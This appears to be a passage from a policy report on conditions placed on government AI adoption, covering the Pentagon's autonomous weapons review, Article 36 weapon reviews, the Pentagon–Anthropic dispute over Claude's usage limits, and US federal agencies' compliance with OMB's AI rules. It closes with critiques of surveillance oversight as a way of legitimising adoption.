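- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. A drone that follows a chosen tank after losing its signal would normally count as one.
- Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by shooting at objects, such as missiles.
- Systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

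A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds would need the review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before development and again before fielding. A third approval must come from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The reviewers check whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and stop or request instructions if it can't. Before development, the reviewers also look at the weapon's safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a final legal review, training for operators and results from realistic tests, including tests of how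 an enemy might interfere.

The directive sets no fixed threshold for meeting any of these requirements. How reliable a weapon must be depends on the harm it could do, and the same three officials decide how much human judgment is appropriate. This flexibility is useful because a missile defence system on a ship and a drone over a town need different rules. But it also means outsiders couldn't tell from the directive whether a given weapon should have failed these requirements.

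The deputy secretary of defense, who signed the directive, can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Like the New Zealand police policy, the directive binds the people who propose a tool much more than it binds the organisation.

The 2023 revision added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed that it was still the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December.

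*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version of the directive should cover more. According to the paper, people read the directive as applying to the drone or missile, but the software that commands many drones may soon choose the targets. A review of the drone alone would then miss the system making the decision.

There seems to be no public record of any particular review, or of reviewers refusing a weapon. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report to it every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the public doesn't see these reports and so can't use them to count refusals. As with the American city councils, the absence of known refusals is hard to interpret, and the armed services may also have designed weapons to qualify for an exemption.

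### Legal review of new weapons

International law has a requirement similar to the legal review that no one can waive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Germany. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

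Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, as treaties ban blinding lasers. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. Reviewers can approve a weapon for some uses only. A weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in the conditions where its owner plans to use it should not pass for that use, though it might be lawful elsewhere, such as against ships on the open sea.

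The Article 36 duty to review new weapons comes at the right time, because it applies from the earliest stages of development. But the state that wants the weapon does the review itself and doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body can overrule it. Article 36 also doesn't specify how to do the review, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure.

AI makes the review harder in two ways. Lawyers have to judge from error rates whether a weapon can distinguish its targets, so they depend on engineers to run good tests. Those error rates can also change with a software update, as they can for police tools, or with a new battlefield. A drone trained to recognise tanks in open country may do badly in a town. A ministry could solve part of this by listing the tested conditions in its approval and requiring a new review for any use outside them.

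Article 36 doesn't apply to every military use of AI. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports is probably not a weapon, and software used to monitor a country's own citizens almost certainly isn't. Those uses fall under other laws, and in 2026 a supplier tried to limit some of them itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. The company's terms allowed many sensitive uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based largely on the two sides'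 emails and memos.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

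On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency production law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

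Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon explained its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law requires and might disable or alter Claude during military operations. He complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Michael later added that in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

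That last complaint is the most serious, if accurate, because a commander can plan around a written limit much more easily than around a phone call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

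Two federal courts have since reached opposite results, under different laws.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
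| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. The California court found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points are true, since the Pentagon could safely run an old model for a while but would eventually need a new one from a supplier it no longer trusted. It could test the new model before using it, as it already did.

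Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and subversion and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive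 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the California ruling.

### Can a supplier's terms replace the state's conditions?

Anthropic's limits were in place before the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon could not cancel them on its own, so in that sense they were binding. They were also based on better knowledge than many official rules, because the company that trains a model knows a lot about how it fails.

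But Anthropic had no means of enforcing them. It can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Its main power was to refuse the next contract, which matters only if the customer has no other supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. A supplier's limit applies across a whole military only if every capable supplier insists on it.

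The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also objects on democratic grounds, arguing that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Anthropic agreed in February that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. Its lawyer answered that a government that dislikes a product's terms can choose not to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. That seems right for an ordinary purchase, but it would be harder to accept if only one company had a model good enough for a vital task, since its terms would then work much like a law that nobody voted for.

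In this case, the limits changed which supplier the Pentagon used but did not lead it to adopt similar limits of its own. NSPM-11 went further and directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the memorandum uses the phrase "pattern of conduct". Other suppliers now have good reason not to propose such limits.

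The state already has a condition on one of the two uses, autonomous weapons. A weapon of this kind that ran on Claude would need the senior review, unless it was exempt or someone waived the requirement. The "all lawful uses" clause does not guarantee that review, because the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change. A statute would be more secure. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows that some senators want one, but a committee vote is an early step. Anthropic's complaint about mass surveillance was about the law itself, so only legislators can settle it.

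A supplier's terms can still be useful evidence. If a company warns that its model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, the buyer can set its own condition and bar that use until the model passes a test. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluated each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They could have recorded which uses each version had passed tests for, and a later defence secretary would then have been disputing a test result rather than a company's values.

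### Secrecy, urgency and adversaries

Armed forces have reasons for resisting conditions that don't apply to police forces, and the first is secrecy. Germany's defence ministry told a court that the armed Heron drone was precise enough to use in cities, but it kept the missile top secret, so outsiders could not check the claim. The ministry had some justification, because publishing test results might help an enemy.

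Members of parliament with security clearance can see such results, though they can't explain their vote to the public. A ministry could also publish how many weapons it reviewed, refused and exempted each year. An enemy would learn very little from those totals, and they would settle the question that Directive 3000.09 leaves open.

Urgency is a stronger objection in 2026 than it was a few years ago. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon group that buys autonomous systems started with $225 million in 2025 and requested roughly $54 billion for 2027. Three officials would struggle to review everything that budget could buy.

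Germany's experience suggests that a body wanting to set conditions on weapons does better to finish the conditions in peacetime than to keep postponing the decision. The committees could approve the missiles within six weeks of the invasion because the ministry had drafted the rules during the earlier debate. But the refusal in December 2020 delayed the availability of armed drones by well over a year, because the ministry had expected them to need about two years of preparation after purchase. That probably did little harm, since few German soldiers were in combat, but the Social Democrats couldn't have known in 2020 that this would remain true.

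*Defining Autonomy* makes the argument about adversaries most directly. It says that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every attack, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But it also states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. Even so, Russia is clearly gaining experience that American forces lack.

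The strength of this argument depends on the condition. A requirement that a weapon hit what its commander intends takes some time to meet, but soldiers need reliable weapons whatever the enemy does. CSIS itself recommends experimenting in American training areas and measuring how systems fail before giving them more autonomy. A rule that a human must approve every strike can be a disadvantage, because an enemy can jam the link to the operator. A government that keeps such a rule has to accept that disadvantage for moral or legal reasons, or limit the rule to places where civilians are present.

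Russian drones are also irrelevant to whether AI should be used to monitor people in the United States. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause covers both this monitoring and autonomous weapons, although the military case for speed applies mainly to the weapons.

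## Keeping conditions in force after adoption: the US federal AI rules

A tool can meet every condition when an agency adopts it and fail several a year later. The vendor may have updated it, the employees who checked its output may have left, or another office may have started using it for a different purpose. US civilian agencies have rules that continue to apply after adoption. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21.

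The memorandum pushes agencies to adopt AI faster and sets conditions on the riskiest uses. It does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk conditions.

### What agencies have to do

The conditions apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use meet this test, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a tool with a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

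For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the tool before deployment and plan for its risks
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the tool reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk
- monitor the tool for harm and for changes in how it performs
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
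- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public comment on the tool, where appropriate

Agencies must complete testing and the impact assessment before they adopt AI, while the other requirements mainly apply during use. None of the requirements has a pass mark. OMB tells agencies to stop using AI if they can't properly reduce its risks, but each agency decides what counts as proper.

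Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply, including for tools they already used. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not meet the conditions by then. If an agency did nothing, its permission to use the tool was supposed to end.

Pilots are exempt from the usual practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum length for a pilot.

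The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, publish a summary and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The Pentagon's deputy secretary can similarly waive reviews of autonomous weapons.

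OMB wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a traveller wrongly flagged by a non-compliant tool can't rely on the memorandum in court. Agencies answer to OMB, which can also rewrite the rules.

Much of the memorandum came from the one it replaced, M-24-10 (OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*), which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses, many of the required practices and the duty to stop non-compliant uses all survived the change of president. That duty had originally applied from December 2024, according to Just Security, and the new memorandum moved the deadline back by 16 months.

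It also narrowed the test. The Biden rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The new test requires the AI to be a principal basis for the outcome, which is harder to show.

### What the inventories showed before the deadline

Outsiders can follow compliance mainly through agencies' annual inventories of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes nine questions about safeguards, but agencies must answer them only for high-impact uses in full deployment.

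Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed were missing some of the required information. An agency may have tested a tool without reporting the test, so the share that lacked the safeguards could be lower. Agencies also had to publish these inventories by 28 January, over two months before the deadline for the safeguards, though they had known about most of them since March 2024.

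Brookings could match just over 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The downgraded uses included software that triages threats at FBI field offices. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time.

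About 15% of the risky uses that Brookings could match stopped being subject to the conditions within a year. That share is small, but it excludes more than 2,000 entries in the 2025 inventories that were new or that Brookings could not match.

### What happened at the deadline

After the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table shows some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

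| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring plans in progress and the independent review unfinished |
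| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

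Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. It had reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, and its deployed tools include some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four of the 94 uses it had deployed, or about 4%. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted the withdrawals, though the department might have retired some of the tools anyway.

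The Environmental Protection Agency's entry is more troubling. The agency reported that it was still using a high-impact tool that did not meet all the requirements, although OMB had told agencies to stop such uses.

Homeland Security had an excuse for its silence, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. It posted an update in July, over three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses, retired some tools and relabeled others. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department still failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

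Smaller agencies were behind too. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board or set up a way to identify high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Escaping the conditions by changing a label

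An agency can avoid the conditions by deciding that its tool is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, by April, agencies had put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact.

Some of these decisions look right. The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were general office assistants at a national laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot and a related product, and few people's rights depend on them.

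Disputes are usually about whether the software's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies often argue that the software only advises and that a person decides. The government's personnel office made this argument in August 2026, when it told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. It said that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the software's work, that review becomes the justification for the decision (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, replied that a summary or recommendation about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

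OMB's wording partly supports the critics. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and it states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Homeland Security nevertheless excused several tools because it did not fully rely on their output, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), but an agency can rely heavily on a tool's output without relying on it fully.

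Froude's main example is a border surveillance tower that detects moving objects, classifies them as human or not, and alerts agents. The department argues that the tower "merely alerts" agents. Froude answers that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent who responds to an alert can check whether it was correct, but can't review what the tower didn't flag.

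The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is easier to apply, but it would cover many trivial tools. The older phrase, "significantly influence", is a reasonable compromise.

An agency could also measure how independent its reviewers are by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into a training exercise and counting how many they catch. The claim that a person decides is credible if the reviewers catch 19 out of 20, but not if they catch only four, because the software is then in effect making the decisions.

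The argument also depends on having enough reviewers. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an agency excuses a tool because people check its output, and those people then leave, the reason for excusing it is gone. An agency could record the number of reviewers and the minutes they spend on each case, and reopen the decision if either falls below a set level.

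### Pilots, waivers and missing entries

Calling a tool a pilot exempts it from most of the conditions and from the nine questions about safeguards. In the July inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, moved its licence plate analysis tool back to pilot status and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, without giving a reason for the change in status. The department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The January inventory also listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

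Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage Brookings could determine were in pilot or pre-deployment. Most are probably labeled correctly, since agencies are trying out a lot of new software. But without a limit on how long a pilot can last, nobody can say when it has become ordinary use.

Waivers have been rare. In April, the Department of Energy reported one for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, even though the tool did not need a waiver because the department did not classify it as high-impact.

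The small number of waivers doesn't show that agencies are complying. A waiver requires a risk assessment specific to the tool and then a new certification every year, while a reclassification requires one written explanation. Agencies are also supposed to publish a justification for each reclassification where the law allows. Customs and Border Protection gave none in the July inventory when it downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it erased the safeguard information it had supplied.

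Homeland Security gave itself a much broader waiver power in a directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The prohibited uses include improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would enable it to monitor a million people.

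Tom Bowman of CDT objected that a rule with "its own off switch" is not a rule, and noted that these waivers need no outside review and never expire. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly certification should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's own practices. This offers less protection for prohibitions found only in the department's directive. ICE said it would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive, but under the new text a use could be consistent because the officer had waived the rule against it.

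Some uses escape the rules because agencies don't report them. Department of Homeland Security agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, in May 2025. FedScoop noted that the news site 404 Media revealed the app before the department included it in an inventory. ICE began using a translation tool for immigration interviews in June 2025, but until July 2026 the department described it as not yet deployed.

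The Small Business Administration left out a fraud detection pilot it had bought from Palantir for $300,000. Its managers told the inspector general that the tool was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud in government services.

Each way of escaping a condition leaves evidence in a different place.

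| How the condition lapses | Where to look | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | Successive inventories side by side, with the written reason for each change | Tools whose names change and that have no permanent ID |
| Endless pilot | The start date next to the stage of development, and the number of cases handled | Pilots whose start date the agency resets or leaves blank |
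| Waiver | The published summary and each year's certification | Waivers of an agency's own rules, if it doesn't publish them |
| Missed deadline | Dated copies of the inventory, and logs of use after the deadline | Safeguards that exist only on paper |
| Silence | Contracts, invoices, press reports and inspectors' audits, compared with the inventory | Free tools and functions inside larger products |

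Dated copies matter because agencies can overwrite their inventories. Reporters could tell that Homeland Security had erased its earlier safeguard entries only because they had both the January and July versions to compare. OMB also lets agencies remove a retired tool from the inventory after listing it as retired once.

### Retesting a tool that changes

Under M-25-21, an impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the tool and requirements for reassessing it after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition covers the right changes, but it is hard to apply in advance, because an agency may have to test the new version to know whether the old results are misleading.

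A simpler rule is to retest after every new version, and at regular intervals in case the vendor changes something without announcing it. OMB allows the agency to test a tool without access to its code, by submitting cases and checking the answers. The agency needs cases that the vendor hasn't used for training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool passed its first test with an error rate of 2%. Every month, the agency tests it on 2,000 new cases with known answers and suspends it if it makes 54 or more errors. An unchanged tool would make about 40 errors and would be suspended by chance about 2% of the time. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, the agency would suspend the tool about four times out of five, and at 4% it would almost certainly do so. Over a year, an unchanged tool would have a roughly one in five chance of failing at least one test, so the agency should plan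 to repeat a failed test quickly.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a more developed way of handling updates. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a plan for future changes to a device when it approves the device. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, and it finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

A plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, an explanation of how it will develop and test each change and what results the new version must achieve, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further approval, as long as it follows the plan. Significant changes outside the plan need a new application.

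For example, a company might plan to retrain its breast screening software on images from a new type of scanner. Its plan could require the retrained version to find at least as many cancers as the old one, without recalling more healthy women, on images not used to train either version. If the new version failed, the company would have to keep the old one in use. The regulator fixes the pass mark before anyone has spent money on the update and wants to release it.

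An agency could put a similar plan in a contract, which would work best for narrow tools whose next few changes the vendor can predict. It would be less useful for a general chatbot, because the vendor may replace the whole model every few months and may not know what will change. For such a tool, the agency should keep access to the old version until the new one has passed its tests. Under the FDA's approach, the company runs its own tests, but a public agency could run them itself.

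### Making an expiry date work

The April 2026 deadline tested expiry dates across the federal government and showed their main weakness. Permission to use non-compliant tools ended, but the software kept working unless someone noticed that a tool had failed to qualify and turned it off. The people best placed to notice were often the tool's users.

An agency can avoid this by making the tool stop automatically. It can set user accounts to close on the expiry date, or let the contract end then unless an official outside the user's office signs a renewal. The official should see the test results, complaints and usage logs before signing. If a sudden stop would be dangerous, as it might be for a hospital tool, the agency can schedule the review several months before the expiry date and arrange a replacement.

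M-25-21 has few dates of this kind. Chief AI officers must certify their waivers every year, but OMB did not specify that a waiver ends if the officer does not certify it. Agencies need to update impact assessments only "periodically". The memorandum does close the council of chief AI officers after five years, unless OMB extends it.

### The same tool for a new purpose

OMB counts a significant change in a tool's context, scope or purpose as a significant modification, so a new purpose should lead to a reassessment even if the software hasn't changed. But OMB also tells agencies to share their AI models across the government, reuse performance assessments and streamline approvals for closely related uses. Homeland Security added similar instructions on sharing to its September directive. Bowman welcomed the preference for open-source code but warned that another office could use a model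 for a mission with quite different effects on privacy and civil rights.

Reuse can save money and avoid duplicate tests, but an agency may learn little about a new use from an old test. Suppose that face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. That error rate is excellent at an airport desk, where the software compares each traveller with one passport photo. If an agent uses the same software at the same setting to search a million photos for a stranger, it will produce about ten false matches per search. A photo taken on a street is also likely to be worse than one taken at a desk.

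An approval should therefore name the purpose, the users and the data as well as the product. The software can enforce part of this by letting only approved users log in and asking them to enter a case number and a reason for each search. Auditors can then look for reasons that don't fit the approval. Another office that wants the tool should have to write its own impact assessment, reusing only the test results from similar conditions. Exempting some users, as San Francisco does for its sheriff, makes these checks easy to bypass.

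### Switching a tool off

OMB's rules apply to the AI function, not to the whole computer system that contains it. An agency can therefore turn off face matching and keep its photo database if the vendor built face matching to run separately. The agency should check this before it buys the system.

Someone also needs the authority to give the order, ideally an official who doesn't depend on the tool to meet targets. Technicians can then cancel the accounts and access keys centrally, which is more reliable than asking thousands of employees to stop. Logs will show whether anyone is still using the tool through another route.

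Agencies may have to stop using an AI tool for reasons unrelated to its performance. When the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the 2025 inventories mentioned the company's Claude 25 times, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. An agency with a plan for doing without a failing tool could use the same plan if a tool's supplier went bankrupt or lost a political dispute.

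The hardest part of withdrawing a tool is often replacing the work it did. A doctor can still do a colonoscopy if Veterans Affairs turns off the software that assists with it, but there may not be enough border agents to watch the same ground if the surveillance towers are turned off. Staff cuts make this worse, because an agency with too few people to check a tool's output probably has too few to do the work without it. Regular rehearsals, such as one day every three months without the tool, would keep staff in practice and show managers how disruptive a real withdrawal would be.

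Agencies also need to review decisions already made with AI. ICE first used its "Hurricane Score" in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. The score rated, from one to five, how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. If officers used a high score to justify closer supervision, retiring the software would not by itself end that supervision. ICE would have to find those cases in its records and decide them again without the score.

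## Telling whether conditions constrained adoption or legitimised it

An agency could write an assessment for every tool, name an official to sign it and publish an inventory, yet still use the same tools it would have used without any rules. The only difference would be a better answer for its critics. Some campaigners believe that most oversight of police surveillance works this way.

### Oversight as a way to manage opposition

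The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition makes this argument most bluntly in *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020). The coalition is a volunteer group in Los Angeles that wants to abolish police surveillance, and it opposes surveillance ordinances as "surveillance bureaucracy". It argues that under these laws the police choose what to propose and write the report describing it. Opponents spend their time on comments and hearings, where officials listen mainly to people who support the police or will compromise with them. The coalition thinks a council vote makes this worse, because the police can then tell objectors that the community controls surveillance.

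The coalition points to New York's POST Act, which gives the public 45 days to comment on each police surveillance policy. The police must consider the comments, but nobody can force them to change the policy. Khan and White, who each lead an activist group in Los Angeles, wrote in early 2021 that reformers who had celebrated the law were already calling it weak. They also described a consultation in Los Angeles that January, after which the police department adopted a facial recognition system that more than 98% of respondents had opposed.

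People who answer a consultation are rarely typical residents, so the 98% does not measure public opinion. Both examples also come from weak procedures, since New York's council had no vote and the Los Angeles comments were not binding. They are good evidence that consultation is a poor way to control adoption, but weaker evidence against a law that lets elected politicians refuse it.

The coalition prefers to campaign directly for bans. It credits its own organising with ending three Los Angeles police programmes in 2019 and 2020, including the predictive policing software PredPol. Other factors may have contributed, but the programmes ended in a city where the coalition had blocked an oversight ordinance.

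The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar problem among American employers. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers opened equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Some of these helped workers, but others were mostly for show. Judges increasingly treated such measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

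Edelman's account suggests that vague conditions are especially easy to satisfy symbolically. If a law requires "appropriate" oversight of a police tool, the police have to decide what that means, and a court or council may later accept their paperwork as the standard. A law that specifies an acceptable error rate leaves the police less room to set the standard themselves.

Critics of the AI industry use the term "ethics washing" for adopting ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it in 2019 to the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that the final text had softened them. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti later warned against the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", or dismissing ethical reasoning altogether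 because companies misuse it.

### Using a flawed law against surveillance

Southerland accepts much of the coalition's criticism. He finds "scant evidence" that oversight laws, apart from outright bans, have been central to stopping police surveillance technologies, and he agrees that a formal process gives the police a ready answer to later complaints. But he thinks opponents of surveillance should still use these laws. When the police comply, residents learn about tools that would otherwise have stayed secret, and campaigners get a public occasion to organise against them.

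Southerland's opening example is Digidog, a robot dog that New York's police acquired in August 2020. Public anger forced them to give it up the following spring, after they had used it about half a dozen times. He doubts that this would have happened without the protests against police violence in the summer of 2020. A law requiring notice before purchase could have let people object before the first deployment.

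Southerland wants to amend the laws and give more power to institutions whose interests match those of the people the police watch most. He quotes a test from the organiser Mariame Kaba, who asks which reforms "don't make it harder for us to dismantle the systems" that abolitionists oppose. A permission that expires unless the council renews it would probably pass this test, but a statute that gives the police lasting legal certainty might not, even if it narrowed what they could do.

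### Consent that real limits have earned

Supporters of oversight can grant most of these facts and still reject the conclusion. If a council bars live scanning and makes the police delete data sooner, residents who then accept the tool haven't been tricked, since they are accepting something different from what the police first proposed. Democratic control ought to win people's agreement by meeting their objections, and on this view legitimation is a problem only when people believe the limits are stronger than they are.

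Many people want limits on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. For policing and warfare, they also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. However, the experiment did not test whether the rules people preferred would make them accept a particular tool.

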